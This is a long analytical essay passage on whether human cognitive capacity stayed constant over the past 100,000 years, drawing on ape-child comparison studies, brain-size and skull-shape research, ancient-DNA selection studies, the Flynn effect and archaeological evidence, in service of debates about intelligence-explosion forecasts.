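If people simply had more general intelligence than other apes, they should do better at every kind of task. If they were specialised for learning from others, young children should be ahead mainly on social tasks. Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested these predictions in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007) by giving the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half.

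The chimpanzees lived in sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo and were ten years old on average. The orangutans lived at a care centre in Indonesia and averaged six. Each participant spent three to five hours on the tests, spread over several days. The physical tasks dealt with space, quantities and causes, and the social tasks with communication, copying and understanding what others see or intend. These are the average percentages of correct responses, with some of the individual tasks:

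| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Judging which of two quantities is larger | 71 | 66 | 64 |
| Finding a hidden reward from the noise it makes | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Gesturing to get a hidden reward | 72 | 74 | 73 |
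| Working out what someone was trying to do | 85 | 59 | 56 |

The children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, but the children scored about twice as high as either ape species on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that the results strongly supported the specialised-learning hypothesis and did not support the general one.

Although the children and apes tied on average on the physical tasks, the children beat the apes on all three causal tasks that did not involve handling a tool, so Herrmann and colleagues allow that the distinctive human ability might be to understand hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions. Participants could also score by guessing on 90 percent of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones, and guessing narrows the differences between scores. If guessing would yield 50 percent on a task, scores of 85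 and 61 are 35 and 11 points above chance, so the first is about three times as far above chance as the second. The tie on physical tasks is therefore weaker evidence of equal ability than it looks.

The testers were human, which might have put the apes at a disadvantage on social tasks. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies of these tasks found no sign that it mattered whether an ape dealt with a human or another ape, and that the apes were bolder than the children in the test setting.

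The experiment can't show that adult humans and adult chimpanzees have similar physical reasoning, because many of the chimpanzees were near or past maturity, while the children had most of their development ahead of them. Human adults can do algebra, and Herrmann and colleagues think this is largely because children use their social skills to absorb what their society knows. They predict that a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human cognitive skills. But brains also mature for many years after the age of two, and the researchers did not follow the children to measure how much of their later ability came from growth and how much from teaching.

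It also doesn't isolate innate social capacity, because the children had already been using language for about a year. It does show that early in life, before any schooling, humans are already far ahead of apes in the skills needed to learn from others, but not obviously ahead in several of the skills needed to deal with objects. Anyone who thinks humans differ from apes by having more of a single general ability has to explain this unevenness.

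### Could the gain happen only once?

If the main difference was that people began to accumulate knowledge, then Vinding may be right that machines cannot repeat the step. Yudkowsky had already taken this possibility seriously. Humans far outnumber chimpanzees and communicate far better, so he accepts that population size and language, not just individual brains, partly explain the Moon landing.

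His paper sketches a case in which nearly all the benefit of sharing knowledge comes at the start. If each of a hundred million people can draw on 1 percent of the others' work, each has the equivalent of a million people's thinking available, a millionfold gain over working alone. Raising the share from 1 percent to 99 percent then multiplies the total by only 99. A machine that shared knowledge perfectly would still gain a great deal, but far less than our ancestors did.

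Other assumptions give the opposite result. Suppose each generation adds one unit of knowledge and passes on a fraction *p* of what it has. The stock settles at 1/(1 − *p*), which is 1 if people pass on nothing, 2 if they pass on half, 10 if they pass on 90 percent, and 100 if they pass on 99 percent. Here the largest gains come from eliminating the last few losses, so a species could have been accumulating knowledge for a very long time and still have most of the benefit ahead of it. Which model is closer to the truth depends on whether knowledge at the time is limited by too few people sharing it or by too much of it getting lost.

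Yudkowsky's general reply is that every improvement happens only once, and there is no particular reason to think such a young species has already made all the big ones. He mentions the printing press, which seems to have brought larger gains than writing or speech, although people had crossed the supposed threshold long before. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks accumulation is all or nothing. But the press didn't increase anyone's innate ability, so the example supports a forecast that better ways of sharing knowledge will speed up technology, without showing how much it would help if individual minds were more intelligent.

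He is less convinced that humans crossed a threshold of generality, beyond which a mind can think about anything thinkable. Many people try to learn linear algebra and fail. With unlimited paper and time, they could in principle follow written instructions for simulating von Neumann's brain, but they still wouldn't understand the algebra. So minds that can carry out any computation could still differ greatly in which ideas they can grasp.

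### One species, and many animals that do not fit

*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* objects more simply that the comparison has a sample size of one. Chimpanzees are more intelligent than leopards, yet leopards sometimes kill them, and chimpanzees have not reshaped the forest to keep leopards out. The post's author, who admits to not being an expert, knows of no general pattern in which the most intelligent animal in a place controls it. A commenter adds that contests between animals often end with one side backing down, and that the more calculating side can lose. In a game of chicken, for example, a rational driver will swerve if the other driver has visibly committed to going straight.

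The usual reply is that intelligence brings little power until it crosses some threshold, and a great deal after that. Commenters suggest that the threshold was weapons, shelter and food storage, or accumulated knowledge. This explains the leopards, but it weakens the forecast. If ability mattered little from mice to chimpanzees and then suddenly mattered enormously, its effects are very uneven, and we can't assume that the next gain in ability will have large effects. There could be another threshold just above us or none at all. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, has also argued that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for anything like technology, so part of the jump may come from a change in what evolution selected for.

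Yudkowsky agrees that the most impressive results all come from a single species, but he takes this as evidence against steeply diminishing returns to improvements in intelligence. If returns did diminish steeply, the leader should have slowed down and its rivals should have nearly caught up. Instead, humans are far ahead of every other species in intelligence, while none of the millions of poisonous species is far ahead of all the others in how poisonous it is.

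A single case is also hard to interpret because only a species that became intelligent can examine it. The step from apes may have been extraordinarily lucky and have failed on countless other planets. Yudkowsky answers with an example about lockpickers, based on work by Robin Hanson, Carl Shulman and Bostrom. Each lockpicker has five hours to open five locks, each of which takes more than five hours on average. Only a lucky few succeed, and their successes tend to be spread fairly evenly over the five hours, even if one lock is ten times harder than another. Similarly, if intelligence required several very improbable steps, a species that became intelligent should find them spread across the history of life, hundreds of millions of years apart. The few million years between *Australopithecus* and *Homo sapiens* are probably too short to contain such a step. This makes it less likely that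 the step from apes was a fluke, but it has no bearing on whether individual intelligence or accumulated knowledge contributed more to what followed.

### Large brains and extinction

In a study of mammals reported by Inside Science, species with larger brains had a higher risk of extinction. One of the researchers, Gonzalez Suarez, called large brains "bad news" for the mammals in the study, though she thought humans were probably an exception. Researchers had earlier found no such effect in birds, possibly because larger-brained birds do not reproduce more slowly.

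In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) draws on the mammal study to argue more broadly against assuming that general intelligence is valuable. Larger-brained mammals have longer pregnancies, wean their young later and have smaller litters, so a brain that helps an individual survive can leave its species slow to recover. Horseshoe crabs have lasted for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. When an asteroid killed about three quarters of all species 66 million years ago, small bodies and varied diets helped animals survive, but Klotz finds no evidence that intelligence did. He adds that people developed nuclear weapons only about 10,000 years after farming, and that no other species has been able to threaten its own existence in this way.

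The comparison with horseshoe crabs is uneven, because they are a group of species and *Homo sapiens* is only one. Klotz himself warns that we see only the simple lineages that happened to survive. No animal alive at the time of the asteroid could have predicted or deflected it. Klotz accepts that a more intelligent species might do better, but considers this speculative.

Klotz's argument also weakens the ape-to-human argument less than his title suggests. He asks whether intelligence helps a species last, while Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue about how much an intelligent species can change the world. A species that can wipe itself out with its own inventions has changed the world a great deal, so if Klotz is right about nuclear weapons, he has given another example of the enormous effects of intelligence, as well as a reason to fear them.

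The extinction of other large-brained hominins, which Klotz does not discuss, is a more direct challenge. Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago despite having brains at least as large as ours. Their existence also complicates Yudkowsky's point about rivals. *Homo sapiens* shared the world with other tool-making hominins for most of its history, so an observer 100,000 years ago would have seen several close competitors, with none far ahead of the others.

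The lesson of the Neanderthals' extinction depends on how able they were. If they were about as able as the people who outlasted them, then a large brain and considerable ability were not enough even for survival. Gonzalez Suarez said of endangered mammals that small, fragmented populations are extremely vulnerable however clever the animals are, and Neanderthals seem to have lived in small, scattered groups. If they were instead slightly less able, and died out for that reason, their extinction would support the ape-to-human argument as a second case in which a small difference in ability had a very large result.

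## Were people 100,000 years ago as able as people today?

Fossils don't clearly show how able Neanderthals or early members of our own species were. The constant-brain argument assumes that early members of our species had about the same innate capacity as we do. Biologists look for evidence in the insides of skulls and, for recent millennia, in DNA. Tools and ornaments are weaker evidence because people can have a capacity without using it.

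### Brain size

Hominin brains roughly tripled in volume over about three million years, from around 450 cubic centimetres in *Australopithecus* to about 1,350 in living people. *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) found that brains grew gradually within each species, rather than in jumps as larger-brained species replaced smaller-brained ones. So a single mutation probably didn't produce the large human brain, and a species can keep its name while its brain changes a great deal. *Homo erectus* skulls, for example, held brains of about 600 to more than 1,200 cubic centimetres. Anthropologists' use of the name *Homo sapiens* for the whole 300,000 years is therefore not evidence that our species' brain stayed the same.

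In our own species, the increase in brain size seems to have slowed or stopped around 100,000 years ago. Several skulls of about that age from the Skhul and Qafzeh caves in Israel held brains of around 1,500 cubic centimetres, larger than today's average. These people were also heavily built, and larger bodies tend to go with larger brains.

Brain size is a poor measure of ability. In *Meta-analysis of associations between human brain volume and intelligence differences* (2015), Pietschnig, Penke and colleagues combined 88 studies of living people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence test scores. Squaring that correlation shows that about 6 percent of the variation in scores is associated with brain volume. Men's brains are on average about a tenth larger than women's, yet men and women have about the same average score on general intelligence tests. Early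 humans with brains the size of ours could therefore have been somewhat more or less able than we are.

### Did brains shrink 3,000 years ago?

Some researchers think that human brains have become smaller over the past 100,000 years. In *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021) analysed nearly a thousand skulls, from early hominins to recent people. They found that brain size began to increase faster about 2.1 million and 1.5 million years ago, and began to decline about 3,000 years ago. They suggested that people had begun to share knowledge and decisions so widely that each person could manage with less brain tissue, and compared this to some ant societies.

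In *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction in brain size?* (2022), Villmoare and Grabowski reanalysed the data and found no decline in brain size over the last 3,000 years, or even the last 300,000. They pointed out that more than half of the skulls came from the last century or so, and only a couple of dozen from the period when the decline supposedly began. People also adopted farming and formed states at very different times in different places, so it would be strange if brains had started shrinking everywhere at once. DeSilva's team replied in 2023 that brains had shrunk, but left the date and cause open.

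The constant-brain argument does not depend heavily on whether brains shrank. A 10 percent decrease would be roughly one standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread around an average) of brain size among people today. Given the correlation of 0.24 between brain size and test scores, that decrease would lower expected scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation, or three to four IQ points, even if the whole correlation came from brain size causing ability. And if brains shrank while technology was speeding up, growing brains can't explain the speedup.

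### Brain shape

The case for a late change in the brain rests more on shape. Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz (2018), in *The evolution of modern human brain shape*, made digital casts of the inside of 20 *Homo sapiens* skulls and compared them with those of living people, Neanderthals and older hominins. The oldest *Homo sapiens* skulls, from about 300,000 years ago, had room for a brain of modern size but were longer and lower. Later skulls were rounder, bulging more at the upper sides and at the back, over the cerebellum. Only the skulls from the last 35,000 years or so fell fully within the range of shapes seen today.

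The published range for when skulls became fully modern in shape, 100,000 to 35,000 years ago, is wide partly because the sample had no skulls from between those dates. Its skulls from roughly 130,000 to 100,000 years ago were not yet fully modern in shape, while those from about 35,000 years ago were, so the change could have been slow or fairly quick.

Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz think the rounder shape reflects changes in how the brain develops around the time of birth, and they note that it appeared at about the same time as more elaborate art and tools. But the face also affects the shape of the skull. Zollikofer, Bienvenu and colleagues (2022), in *Endocranial ontogeny and evolution in early Homo sapiens*, studied skulls of adults and children, including some from Herto in Ethiopia that are about 160,000 years old. The early children's braincases resembled those of living children, while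 the early adults' differed from those of living adults. They concluded that shrinking faces, perhaps because of changes in diet and way of life, had reshaped the adult skull without much change in the brain. If they are right, foragers 160,000 years ago could have had brains like ours, even though their skulls were shaped differently.

Even if the brain did change shape, nobody has shown that a rounder brain works better. Living people's brains also vary in roundness, and researchers have found no clear link between roundness and ability. The skulls are therefore consistent with a change in mental capacity within the last 100,000 years, but they are poor evidence that one happened.

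### How to find selection in ancient DNA

DNA can reveal changes that leave no mark on a skull. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) compared DNA from 15,836 ancient people with DNA from 6,438 living people. The ancient people came from Europe and the neighbouring Near East and lived over a span of 18,000 years. The data for 10,016 of them were new.

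They were looking for directional selection, in which a gene variant becomes steadily more or less common because it affects how many offspring its carriers leave. Variants also change in frequency for other reasons. When farmers moved into Europe, and when herders from the steppe followed them, nearly every variant changed in frequency at once, whether it was useful or not. The method deals with this roughly as follows:

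1. Measure how genetically similar each person is to every other person.
2. Use that similarity to predict how common a particular variant should be among the people of each time and place.
3. Add a selection coefficient, *s*, which pushes the variant in the same direction everywhere and at all times.
4. Check whether adding *s* improves the prediction by more than chance would.
5. Repeat this for each of 9.7 million variants.

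Akbari and colleagues found 479 places in the genome where the probability of selection was above 99 percent, while earlier studies had found about 20 at most. Leaving out a group of immune genes, the median strength of selection was 0.86 percent per generation. A rare variant with that advantage doubles in frequency in about 80 generations, or 2,000 years. They estimate at least 3,800 cases of selection altogether, but directional selection accounts for only about 2 percent of all changes in frequency. Migration and chance produced most of the rest.

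The clearest cases involve immunity. Thousands of variants influence behaviour and mental ability, each by a tiny amount, so selection on any one of them is nearly impossible to see. The team therefore added them up in polygenic scores. For each person the score is

*S* = *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + *β*₃*x*₃ + …

where *x* is the number of copies of a variant the person carries (0, 1 or 2) and *β* is how strongly that variant is associated with the trait among people living today.

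| Polygenic score for | Change over 10,000 years, in standard deviations of the score |
|---|---|
| Intelligence-test results | +0.74 ± 0.12 |
| Years of schooling | +0.63 ± 0.13 |
| Household income | +1.12 ± 0.12 |
| Walking pace | +0.87 ± 0.13 |
| Body fat percentage | −1.04 ± 0.13 |
| Schizophrenia | −0.74 ± 0.12 |

These figures are trends corrected for ancestry. All six also passed a test that used only the direction of each variant's effect, and another that compared each variant's effect with its selection coefficient.

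### Is the trend real?

Population mixing has misled geneticists before, most famously about height. When Akbari and colleagues ran an ordinary regression of the height score on date, they found a highly significant trend, but it disappeared after they corrected for ancestry. The correction therefore removes at least one well-known false signal.

They tried two further checks on years of schooling, for which they had the most data. One used the effects of genetic variants measured in East Asia. Those effects matched selection in ancient West Eurasia in all three tests, and migrations within Europe cannot have produced that match. The other check used studies of families. A child gets a random half of each parent's variants, so ancestry does not distort comparisons within families. This check also gave evidence of selection, but the evidence was weak. Chance alone would produce results at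 least as strong with a probability of 1.6 to 2.9 percent.

Neither check used intelligence-test results directly, but the scores for schooling and test results overlap a good deal, so the checks support the test-score trend indirectly. When the team split the schooling score into cognitive and non-cognitive parts, both showed selection, with no significant difference between them. The trend is probably real, but we don't know whether natural selection favoured thinking ability itself.

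The score for brain volume showed no sign of selection. This is mild evidence against a recent inherited decline in brain size, at least in West Eurasia. It also means that whatever made the test-score variants more common did not visibly do so by enlarging brains.

### What exactly went up?

Reich, the senior author, discussed the work with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *David Reich*. Patel rounded the change to one standard deviation and inferred that the median had moved to what was once the 85th percentile. His inference is true of the polygenic score but not of intelligence. Savage, Jansen and colleagues (2018) used genetic data from about 270,000 people to build a score that accounted for about 5 percent of the differences in intelligence test results. By that figure, two living people whose scores differ by 0.74 standard deviations would differ by about 0.17 standard deviations in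 test results on average, or two and a half IQ points. The full genetic change could have been larger, because the score misses many relevant variants. It could also have been smaller, or zero, if selection acted on another trait that shares variants with test results.

There are many candidates for the underlying trait. The same variants overlap heavily with those that protect against the risk factors for type 2 diabetes. Reich said the schooling score is also closely related to the age at which women have their first child, and that the schooling signal disappears after controlling for that age. He wondered whether the underlying trait was a tendency to plan ahead or delay gratification, or a choice between having many children and investing more in each of a few. He described these ideas as hand-waving.

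Scores are even less reliable for comparing different ancient populations. They often rely on markers near the variants that matter, and Hawks explains in *How human evolution has been speeding up* that patterns of neighbouring variants differ between populations. A score calibrated on living Britons can therefore be badly wrong about people with a different history. Reich said that the estimate for Europe's hunter-gatherers is three standard deviations below today's mean, while the early farmers who replaced most of them were already at today's mean. That gap does not establish that the farmers were far more intelligent. The 0.74 trend largely avoids this problem because the method tests for changes within groups of similar ancestry.

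The Broad Institute's press release about the work, *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution*, says that the results "do not mean that Europeans evolved to be smarter". It also says that a variant may have spread because it lay next to a useful one. Akbari and colleagues note that selection can reverse, as it did in Iceland over the past century, when the variants associated with more schooling became less common.

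### Does this explain slow prehistoric change?

Some commentators draw a much bolder conclusion from this kind of evidence. *Recent Increase*, a short online text, says invention was so rare in the deep past because people "weren't smart enough yet". If this were right, the first premise of the constant-brain argument would be false, and the history of technology would be evidence that ability sets the pace of technological change.

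The dates fit better with the idea that new ways of living changed what natural selection favoured than with the idea that rising ability produced those ways of living. Reich told Dwarkesh that selection on the test-score variants was strongest between about 4,000 and 2,000 years ago, at a rate equivalent to two standard deviations per 10,000 years. That is about 0.4 standard deviations in 2,000 years, or more than half of the total change. By then people in the region had been farming for thousands of years, and Mesopotamia already had cities and writing. In the last 2,000 years, which include the Industrial Revolution, the trend was close to zero.

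Geography is a further difficulty, because people in China, Central America and West Africa took up farming independently of the variants' spread in Europe. A defender could reply that ability rose in those places too, and there is now some evidence of parallel selection. In *Convergent natural selection at both ends of Eurasia*, Barton, Rohland and colleagues applied the method to 1,862 ancient people from East Eurasia and found that selection on complex traits was highly correlated with selection in the west. The western results therefore shouldn't be dismissed as peculiar to one region. But they interpret the similarity as a response to the two regions' parallel shifts to food production, so it does not explain why people began to farm.

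We also can't extend the trend backwards. At 0.74 standard deviations per 10,000 years, people 100,000 years ago would have been more than seven standard deviations below us, which is hardly believable for people who raised children, hunted large animals and spread across continents. Akbari and colleagues argue that if selection had been this strong and steady for tens of thousands of years, Europeans and East Asians should have completely different versions of many genes, but they have hardly any such differences. Selection must have fluctuated or been weaker in the past.

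Hawks reached a similar conclusion in 2007 from the DNA of living people. He and his colleagues found hundreds of variants that had spread quickly within the last 40,000 years, in samples of African and East Asian as well as European ancestry, and inferred that selection had sped up. The traits they could identify included pigmentation, digestion, kidney function and immunity. Humans kept evolving after they became anatomically modern, but a population can adapt to drinking milk or resisting malaria without becoming better at inventing things.

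Economists have a more careful version of the idea. In a model described in a University of Warwick evidence brief, evolution speeds up technological progress until even parents with a moderate interest in education invest in it. Education and innovation then drive each other, and evolution is no longer needed. This could explain why industry took off without a continuing genetic trend. But selection on the test-score variants had faded about 1,800 years before the first factories, so in West Eurasia something else would have had to sustain progress in between.

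A small rise in average ability could also matter because it would make exceptional people more common. If test results follow a bell curve and the average rises by 0.17 standard deviations, the share of people above the old three-standard-deviation mark goes from about 0.13 percent to 0.23 percent, or about 70 percent more such people in a population of the same size. But the population grew by far more than 70 percent over the same 10,000 years, and Ogburn and Thomas's list of simultaneous inventions suggests that new technology rarely depended on any one person.

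### Test scores rose quickly without genetic change

In the twentieth century, average scores on intelligence tests rose in many countries, often by about three points per decade. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it. In *Massive IQ Gains in 14 Nations* (1987), he reported that young Dutch men tested for military service in 1982 scored about 20 points higher on a test of abstract visual puzzles than those tested in 1952.

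The Dutch gain of twenty points is 1.33 standard deviations, and it took roughly one generation. The ancient-DNA trend is about 0.002 standard deviations per generation. Even if a standard deviation of the polygenic score were as large as a standard deviation of test results, the Dutch gain would be about 700 times as fast, which is far too fast for natural selection.

In *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018) confirmed that environmental changes caused Norwegian men's intelligence test scores to rise from one birth year to the next and later to fall. They found the same rise and fall when they compared brothers, who have the same parents, so changes in which families had more children could not be responsible.

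Researchers disagree about which parts of the environment mattered. The geneticist Gerald Crabtree believes human intelligence is in slow genetic decline. According to Scientific American's *Homo (Sans) Sapiens*, he attributes the higher scores to less lead in petrol and paint, iodine in salt, and more practice at taking tests. The psychologist Richard Nisbett puts more weight on culture. In LSE's *Are humans getting smarter*, a report on one of his lectures, he argues that culture affects even supposedly culture-free tests that use black-and-white shapes.

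In daily life, Dutch fathers of 1952 were much closer to their sons in ability than the scores suggest. In many countries gains were largest on abstract puzzles and much smaller in vocabulary and arithmetic, so people improved mainly at a style of thinking that schools and modern jobs encourage. In the terms used earlier, realised ability rose while innate capacity stayed about the same. An adult brought here from 100,000 years ago would probably do terribly on the Dutch test, but that score would be almost no guide to what the same person could have learned as a child.

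### How far back does the capacity go?

Boas could not use living peoples to rule out a change in mental ability before their ancestors separated, but geneticists now know that some of them separated very long ago. Reich told Dwarkesh that the Khoisan of southern Africa and the rainforest hunter-gatherers of central Africa have substantial ancestry from lineages that diverged from others 200,000 to 300,000 years ago. People from all these groups can go to college and do everything that anyone else does. The simplest explanation is that their shared ancestors already had this capacity.

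The simplest explanation may be wrong. Useful variants could have spread between the groups when they later mixed, or capacity could have risen in parallel in several places. In 2016, Swapan Mallick and colleagues in Reich's laboratory searched the genome for any stretch that nearly all living people had inherited from a single ancestor within the last 100,000 to 200,000 years. Such a stretch would exist if one crucial mutation had spread to everybody in that time. They found none more recent than 400,000 to 500,000 years ago, which rules out that kind of change. The search would have missed an accumulation of small changes in the same direction.

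The case that people were as able as they are today is stronger for about 70,000 years ago. According to Reich, the ancestors of almost everyone alive today still formed one population then. Their descendants later took up farming and built states on several continents, often with no contact between them. The necessary ability could have evolved separately in each place, but it is more plausible that they inherited it from that shared population.

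We can reasonably assume that people 100,000 years ago had a capacity close to ours, though not identical, but the assumption is much less secure for people 300,000 years ago. The constant-brain argument can still hold with a more cautious date of 70,000 years ago. If people had the capacity for farming only from then, they still went about 58,000 years, or some 2,300 generations, before any of them are known to have farmed.

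## What can tools and ornaments reveal about ability?

Skulls and DNA leave much uncertain about how capable people were more than 70,000 years ago. Tools and ornaments are far more plentiful, and archaeologists have long used them to estimate when minds like ours appeared. But an object sets only a lower limit on its maker's ability. For example, a novelist's shopping list shows that she can write, but not whether she can write a novel.

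### What a piece of ochre can prove

At Blombos Cave, near the southern tip of Africa, excavators found two pieces of ochre, a red mineral pigment, with criss-cross lines cut along their edges. In *Archaeology and the Origins of Modern Humans*, Paul Mellars (2002) put their age at 75,000 to 80,000 years and considered them the earliest unambiguous abstract designs then known. People at the cave also pierced sea shells to make beads at about the same time.

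Whoever cut the lines could hold a hard point steady and keep to a regular pattern that had no obvious practical use. The beads are pierced shells, which need a string. The string rotted long ago, but somebody must also have known how to make it from plant fibre or sinew.

Other conclusions are less secure. Many archaeologists treat ornaments and designs as signs of language, because people can use a bead to show strangers who they are only if the strangers know what it means. But we don't know what the lines or the beads meant, if anything. In *Reconsidering the link between past material culture and cognition*, Stibbard-Hawkes cites evidence that children's understanding of symbols does not develop in step with their grammar, so one is a poor guide to the other. No pattern of scratches could show whether the person who cut the ochre had the ability to learn algebra.

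Archaeologists sometimes overestimate even the minimum ability needed to make an object. Proffitt, de Sousa Medeiros and colleagues found in *Flake production* (2025) that yellow-breasted capuchin monkeys in Brazil accidentally make sharp stone flakes while cracking nuts. The flakes resemble those associated with early hominins, so someone who didn't know that monkeys had made them might conclude that the makers had planned a cutting tool. A criss-cross engraving is unlikely to be an accident, but before inferring ability from cruder objects, archaeologists have to establish that someone made them on purpose.

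### What rots

Stibbard-Hawkes, an anthropologist at Durham University, argues that archaeologists often treat a lack of complex objects as evidence that people lacked ability. Making complex objects takes ability, but people who left none were not necessarily less able. The archaeologist Steven Mithen defended a version of this inference because he thought it "intuitively unlikely" that people would express themselves in perishable materials without also doing so in bone and stone.

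Stibbard-Hawkes tested that intuition on three African peoples who lived mainly by foraging when anthropologists recorded their belongings: the Hadza of Tanzania, the Mbuti of the Congo and the G//ana of Botswana. All three have complex languages, myths and music, and nobody doubts that their minds are modern. He listed the materials in 256 kinds of artefact, classing stone, bone, metal and eggshell as materials that would normally last, and wood, bark and fibre as ones that would not. He counted anything decorated, musical or ornamental as symbolic, and included toys, so that doubtful cases would count against his thesis.

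| | Hadza | Mbuti | G//ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of artefact recorded | 90 | 97 | 69 |
| Estimated chance that an artefact has a lasting part* | 17% | 8% | 24% |
| The same chance for a symbolic artefact* | 13% | 6% | 34% |
| Kinds of symbolic artefact with a lasting part* | 2 | 1 | 4 |

*Leaving out artefacts with traded materials such as metal, glass and plastic.

Five of the seven symbolic artefacts were beadwork, and most of those used ostrich eggshell. The Hadza have also made beads from twigs, tubers and acacia pods, and the Mbuti use seeds. The only Mbuti item among the seven was a ritual trumpet, which people more often make from wood than from horn. A future archaeologist who judged minds by durable symbols could easily conclude that the Mbuti did not have modern minds.

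The test has some weaknesses. It leaves out traded materials, but iron and plastic have replaced stone and wood in some of these peoples' tools, so it may make their ancestors' belongings look more perishable than they were. Stibbard-Hawkes also counted kinds of artefact rather than individual objects. A single bead-maker can scatter thousands of eggshell beads, so the G//ana would probably be quite visible to archaeologists.

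The absence of an object can be evidence that a people didn't make it, if archaeologists have searched enough places. Suppose a people who wore shell beads left one that archaeologists would find at one campsite in twenty. The chance of finding none would be about 60 percent after ten campsites but only about 0.6 percent after a hundred, so finding none at a hundred would be strong evidence that the people didn't wear shell beads. But if they made their beads from seeds, which rarely survive, archaeologists could learn nothing about their minds from even a thousand campsites without beads.

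Wood does occasionally survive. At Kalambo Falls, an exceptionally well-preserved site in Zambia, archaeologists found logs that someone had shaped and fitted together about 476,000 years ago, long before the earliest known *Homo sapiens*. The find changed the mind of the archaeologist who led the study. He told Scientific American that he would never have thought people before our species had the capacity to plan such a thing.

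### The human revolution and its critics

Archaeologists long treated a set of finds such as ornaments, art, complex tools and long-distance exchange as the mark of minds like ours, and called the set behavioural modernity. In Europe these finds seem to appear together. Mellars listed a dozen changes between about 43,000 and 35,000 years ago (in radiocarbon years, which understate true ages by a few thousand years in this period). They included long, regular stone blades, shaped tools of bone and ivory, many beads, bird-bone flutes, carved figures, and shells carried several hundred kilometres. He thought these changes together might be as important as the later change to farming.

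Richard Klein, an archaeologist at Stanford University, attributes a sudden change within Africa about 50,000 to 40,000 years ago to genetic mutations that affected the brain, according to *Regional patterns of diachronic technological change in the Howiesons Poort*. Klein considers only carefully made ornaments and representational art to be indisputably symbolic, and he notes that archaeologists have not found even the more doubtful kinds of symbolic object at most earlier African sites. If he is right, a rise in ability transformed technology within our own species, which gives the ape-to-human argument a second example, much closer to the case forecasters care about.

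The European finds are weak evidence for this, because the new objects arrived with new people. Mellars stressed that the most striking changes coincided closely with the spread of anatomically modern humans across a continent where Neanderthals had lived. Similarly, someone digging in Sydney would find an abrupt change from stone tools to iron and glass in 1788, because British ships arrived that year. Mellars also accepted that many of the European novelties had appeared in Africa at least 20,000 to 30,000 years earlier, and he left open how far they required new mental capacities. The genome search by Mallick and colleagues is further evidence against Klein's mutation, since it found no sign of a single recent mutation that had spread to everyone.

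Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks (2000) argued that there had been no revolution. On their account, people in Africa developed the supposedly modern behaviours one at a time, in widely separated places. Mellars reports that they traced the process back 250,000 to 300,000 years. Later discoveries have mostly strengthened their case. These are some of the earliest known or claimed examples, mainly from the reviews by Mellars and Stibbard-Hawkes:

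| Evidence | Approximate age in years | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Joined wooden structure | 476,000 | Zambia |
| Stone tools attached to handles or shafts | 500,000–280,000 | Africa |
| Use of ochre | 295,000 | Kenya |
| Stone heated to make it easier to work | 164,000 | South Africa |
| Pierced shell beads | 142,000 | North Africa |
| Burials with grave goods | 110,000–90,000 | Israel |
| Engraved ochre | 80,000–75,000 | South Africa |
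| Paintings of animals | 45,500 | Indonesia |

These dates span more than 400,000 years, so one sudden change in the brain is unlikely to explain the behaviours. But the dates don't rule out a slow rise in ability, which could also have produced new behaviours one at a time.

John Shea, an archaeologist at Stony Brook University who makes stone tools himself, rejects the idea of modernity. According to the Wilson Quarterly's *The Revolution That Wasn't*, he examined tools from a 195,000-year-old site in Ethiopia and found nothing primitive about them. Stone tools from eastern Africa varied widely between 284,000 and 6,000 years ago, without a steady accumulation of techniques. Shea concludes that people made the tools their surroundings required, using what they had inherited, and that archaeologists should study this variability instead of looking for the moment when people became modern.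 His evidence removes a reason to believe in a jump in ability. But if stone tools mostly depend on local needs, they would also be a poor way to detect a jump that did happen.

In *The revolution that still isn't*, Scerri and Will (2023) reviewed the African finds region by region and disagreed with Klein and, in part, with McBrearty and Brooks. They found that innovations appeared at different times in different regions, lasted for different periods, and alternated with long stretches of little change. The whole package did not appear at one date or accumulate steadily across the continent. Scerri and Will think that this pattern had several causes, that the size and connectedness of populations was a key one, and that people's cognitive capacities were similar throughout.

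The objects don't establish that last claim, because a patchy record of beads can't show that people's ability stayed the same any more than missing beads can show that they lacked it. Better support comes from people who lived much more recently. *Continuity of the Middle Stone Age into the Holocene* reports that after the last ice age had ended, some African groups were still making fairly ordinary Middle Stone Age tools, a kind first made about 300,000 years ago. Groups with radically different toolkits lived near one another for thousands of years. Hardly anyone would claim that the people with the older toolkit had less capable minds, so the same tools are no evidence that people who lived 200,000 years earlier did.

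### Counting the steps in a stone tool

Much of this dispute depends on which objects each archaeologist considers impressive. In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, Paige and Perreault (2024) tried a more uniform measure to find out when hominins began to depend on cumulative culture, meaning knowledge built up over generations until no individual could have invented it alone.

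They broke each way of making stone tools into steps, which they called procedural units. Preparing the edge of a stone before striking it, for example, adds a step to simply striking off a flake. Paige and Perreault then needed to know how many steps someone could manage without inherited techniques. For this baseline they used the tools of chimpanzees and other primates, experiments with people who had never worked stone, and experiments in which flakes were struck at random. ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) gives the results:

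| Period | Steps per technology | Compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 1–6 | Within it |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4–7 | Overlapping and slightly above |
| After 600,000 years ago | 5–18 | Often far above |

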